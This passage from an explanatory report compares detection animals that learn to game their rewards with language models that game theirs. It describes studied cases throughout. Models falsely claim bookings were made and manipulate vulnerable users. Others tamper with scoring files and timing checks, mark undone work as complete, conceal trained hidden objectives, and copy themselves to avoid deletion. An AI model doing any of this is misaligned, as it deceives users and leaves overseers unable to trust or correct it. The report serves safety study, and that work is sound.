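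The dogs that may have memorised urine samples from a prostate cancer training set fit this comparison well. Dogs and neural networks can both score well on familiar samples for the wrong reason, and both can be checked with new samples. It is less clear that this counts as specification gaming, because the trainers rewarded correct answers and the fault lay in a set of samples that let the dogs succeed without learning what cancer smells like. It does count if "task specification" includes the choice of training environment, as it does in Krakovna and colleagues' broad use of the term.

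*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) applies the Clever Hans lesson to training a model to explain its reasoning. People can judge whether an explanation sounds careful, but they cannot easily tell whether it matches the computation that produced the answer. Training may therefore make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

*On reward functions* (2018), a short blog post, compares Kelly with a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but they also rewarded it for hitting blocks along the course. The boat went round in circles, repeatedly hitting the same blocks. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

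In both cases, an intermediate step earned more reward than the goal. The evidence for the boat is much stronger, because OpenAI had the score and a recording of the game, while Kelly's story depends on a trainer's memory. The blog post quotes a 2003 Guardian version in which Kelly also used a saved fish to lure gulls, which she then traded for more fish. If that happened, she was attracting the gulls that her trainers rewarded her for removing, as well as splitting up litter.

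*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, 16 of them new and told first-hand by the scientists involved. Dharna and colleagues checked the accounts for accuracy, which nobody could fully do for Kelly's story. But like Kelly's story, the collection provides little evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI models with drug dogs, mine-detection rats or other detection animals, so the comparisons below on unchecked alerts, handler cueing and known positives are this report's own.

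### Unchecked alerts and unchecked answers

The nearest match to a dog rewarded for every alert is a chatbot trained on the approval of users who cannot check what it tells them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained Llama towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

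In one setting, the model had to make bookings with a tool whose output the user could not see. The tool returned an error, which in one example included an instruction not to give false information. After training, the model replied to the user that it had made the booking. It had learned to give good news, which earned approval whether or not the booking existed. This corresponds to the last row of the worked example, where the dog alerts everywhere.

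The researchers then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and behaved properly with the rest. It might recommend a cigarette to a gameable user who was trying to quit smoking. Under the alerting rule, a dog that can tell real searches from training should behave similarly. Such a model is hard to catch with spot checks, because a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including none with a gameable user.

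Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The first result is similar to the case of a drug dog that passes certification in the training yard but alerts at nearly every car on the road.

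This was a laboratory experiment with simulated users, and the paper acknowledges that the feedback was not realistic for all users. It is closer to the free-food experiment with dogs than to the record of a working dog. It supports the same conclusion, that unchecked rewards can produce false reports, but does not show how often this happens with real users.

### Handler cueing and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to say what it infers the user wants to hear. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that researchers have no consistent definition of it and apply the word to agreeing with a user's false claim, praising excessively and withholding criticism. Only agreement with a false claim closely resembles handler cueing, because the user reveals a belief about the answer and the chatbot repeats it in what appears to be an independent report.

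*Ask Don't Tell*, a research summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that chatbots tend to reply more sycophantically to statements than to questions, particularly when the user sounds certain. Rewording the message as a question before the model answers reduces the sycophancy. The rewording hides the expected answer from the model, as blinding the handler hides it from a detection dog.

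The chatbot experiments are easier to interpret than the one in the church, where researchers could not tell the dog's error from the handler's. A chatbot's reply is written down, and researchers can put the same question to the same model with and without the cue as often as they like, with nothing carrying over between trials.

But the two problems probably arise differently. A dog learns to follow its handler because the handler's behaviour predicts the target, whereas a chatbot may earn approval for agreement itself, because some people prefer replies that support their views. In one setting that Williams and colleagues built, the model learned to infer users' political opinions from their questions and to agree strongly, even with harmful views. This kind of sycophancy combines handler cueing with unverified reward. Hiding the user's opinion would remove the cue but leave the faulty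 reward in place.

### Known positives and hidden tests

Programmers often judge a coding model by automated tests, because it writes more code than they can review. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave models 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The models could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not tests that combined the features as a real user would. All the leading models passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure gaming.

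Hidden tests are like known positives in that staff know the right answer and the learner cannot tell which items staff will check. Both methods fail if the learner can tell, for example if a rat can distinguish TNT-scented spots from mines or a model can recognise a test.

Known positives mainly let a handler keep rewarding an animal during real work without the risk of rewarding a false alert, whereas hidden tests mostly measure whether a model's success is genuine, as a blank search does for a dog. If developers also rewarded a model for passing the hidden tests, training would fit it to those tests and make them less useful for measurement. Developers would then have to keep writing new tests, as dog teams have to keep hiding new targets.

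Some of the gap that Zhao and colleagues measure may also come from lack of skill. A model could write each feature honestly and still fail to make the features work together, just as a dog can fail a new test because the test is harder.

### Where truffle pigs differ

The truffle pig is a poor example of specification gaming. It liked truffles before it was trained, and no proxy reward has diverged from the intended goal.

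The closer match in AI would be a system with an aim of its own that conflicts with its operator's. The experiment in which an email assistant hides a message about its replacement cannot distinguish such an aim from the desire for a high rating, which the researchers designed the setting to detect. The Brelands' pigs rooted at their coins even though they lost food by doing so. Like the pigs, language models start reinforcement learning with existing tendencies, which they get from the human writing they first learned to predict. Whether those tendencies can resurface in a similar way, even when they reduce the reward, is a separate question from gaming.

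### Does the learner come to want the reward?

A dog whose alerts have drifted may sit down out of habit, without thinking about the toy. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems that game their rewards have only learned habits or pursue reward as a goal.

Those who favour the habit view point to how basic reinforcement learning works. The model acts, then the training procedure scores the actions and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model does not receive the score. On this view, reward selects some behaviours over others, and the common picture of a dog getting a biscuit is misleading. A program trained on the video game CoinRun is an example. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. Running right had always earned the reward, so nothing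 in training favoured a more specific behaviour.

One reply is that a dog's brain does not receive the biscuit either. The taste triggers signals that change the brain, much as a score changes a model's parameters. Many reinforcement learning methods also train part of the system to predict reward, so the system has some internal representation of what earns a high score.

The other side argues that a capable system is likely to learn to pursue reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes "reward-seekers", which pursue a high reward on the current task, and related systems that pursue other goals, such as continued deployment. It argues that such goals are simple and would have worked well throughout training. Its author calls the analysis speculation about the future.

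Marks, Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that a model can behave as the second view describes. They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, which are programs that score replies automatically by imitating human ratings. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also exploited the other five, along with new flaws described only in the prompt, which it would not have done if it had only learned habits such as adding chocolate to recipes.

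But the researchers built such a model deliberately, explicitly teaching it about the flaws and rewarding it for exploiting them, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports an intermediate result. Models trained on examples of harmless cheating went on to cheat in new ways, including hacking a chess game to win it, and some tried to avoid deletion by copying themselves. This behavior is broader than a habit, but avoiding deletion has no obvious connection with earning a high score.

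Williams and colleagues examined the private reasoning that their trained models wrote before replying. Some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the models wrote distorted justifications for whatever the training had rewarded. This fits the habit view better, although written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model is doing.

On balance, the experiments show that a language model can pursue reward, but not that gaming usually involves this. The distinction matters because a model with a habit should improve once developers stop rewarding the habit, while a model that pursued high scores would look for the next flaw. Marks and colleagues also found that outside observation may not reveal whether a model pursues reward. Four teams tried to discover their model's hidden objective, which the researchers had trained it to conceal. The three teams that succeeded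 all had access to the model's parameters and training data. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

A trainer could easily run a similar experiment with a dog by letting it play with its toy until it lost interest, then starting a search. If the dog alerted as often as usual, it would be acting from habit, and if it alerted less, it would be working for the toy.

### Does learning continue after release?

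Detection animals keep learning during real searches, because every toy a handler gives reinforces what the animal just did. Developers normally fix a language model's parameters before releasing it, so a user's approval does not change the model immediately. The kind of drift seen in animals would have to happen between versions, when developers train the next version on feedback from the last.

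A model with fixed parameters also keeps its skills without any reward, so extinction is not a problem. Its developers can reward only the work they can check, which spares them the handler's dilemma of rewarding every alert or none. They face the dilemma again if they want to train a model on work that nobody can readily check, such as giving personal advice. They then need some other basis for reward, and the recipient's approval is easy to collect.

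Models can still adapt within a single conversation. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave OpenAI models tasks that they could pass only by gaming. In one, a model had to edit a checklist to show research it had not done as complete. After each failed attempt, the researchers showed the model its score and asked it to reflect on how to do better. GPT-4o-mini never gamed the task in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of sessions with feedback. For other models the rate rose from almost zero to as much as 97%.

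None of this changed the models' parameters, so whatever a model worked out was gone in the next conversation, whereas a dog carries a bad lesson into its next search. But every copy of a released model has the same flaws, while Lex's habits affected only the cars Lex sniffed.

Users and developers can also tell a language model not to cheat, which no handler can do with a dog. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that naming and forbidding the specific exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The instruction helped much less with coding, and in real use nobody would know every exploit in advance. Letting a model skip an impossible task also helped in some settings. In data entry, it cut the gaming rate to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for the other models. This resembles rewarding a dog for indicating "nothing here", and it may have a similar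 drawback, because a model that is allowed to skip tasks might skip some it could have done.

### Can the learner act on the check?

A language model working on a computer sometimes has access to the rule that decides whether it is rewarded, but a dog has no access to the rule that decides whether it gets the toy. The dog can influence that decision only through its handler, for instance by sitting convincingly.

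In the data entry setting, the scoring file was in the same folder as the tasks. It checked that there were three entries, each 200 to 500 characters long. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the file, found that only the format mattered, and invented a summary of the missing article. In one of METR's tests, o3 had to make a program run faster, and it eventually altered the timing measurements.

Krakovna and colleagues call interference of this kind reward tampering when it changes the objective itself. They describe an earlier and simpler case in which people judged by video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This requires no intention to deceive. Training strengthened the positions that earned approval, and a dog could learn in the same way to sit whenever its handler leans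 forward.

The animal comparison is therefore weakest as a guide to the risks of tampering. A handler's worst outcome is a dog whose alerts mean nothing. Lex's record at least showed that officers had found nothing in many of the cars, but a system that can rewrite its own score could also make its record look excellent.

Some alignment researchers see a related risk in punishing the gaming that developers catch. During training, a penalty for cheating looks the same as a penalty for being caught, so a model may learn to cheat only where nobody checks. The animal evidence partly fits this, since most of the rats in the trial with hoed plots learned which ground brought rewards, and they did not need any idea of being watched to do so.

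### Does greater ability make gaming worse?

Krakovna and colleagues expected better learners to find loopholes that poorer ones would miss. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reported experiments on simulated agents trained with different model sizes, training times and other resources. It likewise warned that gaming would become more pronounced as developers increased these resources, unless someone found countermeasures.

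Some later evidence supports this. In the experiment with feedback, the more capable models found the gaming strategy in fewer attempts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw models without reasoning training fail at complicated tasks before they could cheat. Asking models to reason for longer raised gaming slightly overall, but lowered it in at least one setting for every model.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with smaller models showing larger gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. The developer may also matter more than ability, since Grok 4 and the Claude models were all among the most capable of their time but were at opposite ends of the range.

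The alerting rule suggests how both patterns can hold. Suppose the handler in the worked example rewards a tenth of false alerts. A dog with a sensitivity of 2 gives false alerts at 14% of clean places, and one with a sensitivity of 3 does so at 6%. The better dog gains less by guessing because it finds real targets more reliably. Similarly, a model that can do a task properly gains less by faking it. If the handler rewards a fifth of false alerts, however, both dogs should alert everywhere. Ability should therefore reduce gaming only while doing the task properly earns more reward than a convincing imitation.

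The rule doesn't account for the possibility that a more capable model may be better at both doing the task and exploiting the loophole, whereas a better nose doesn't help a dog work out how its handler decides when to reward it.
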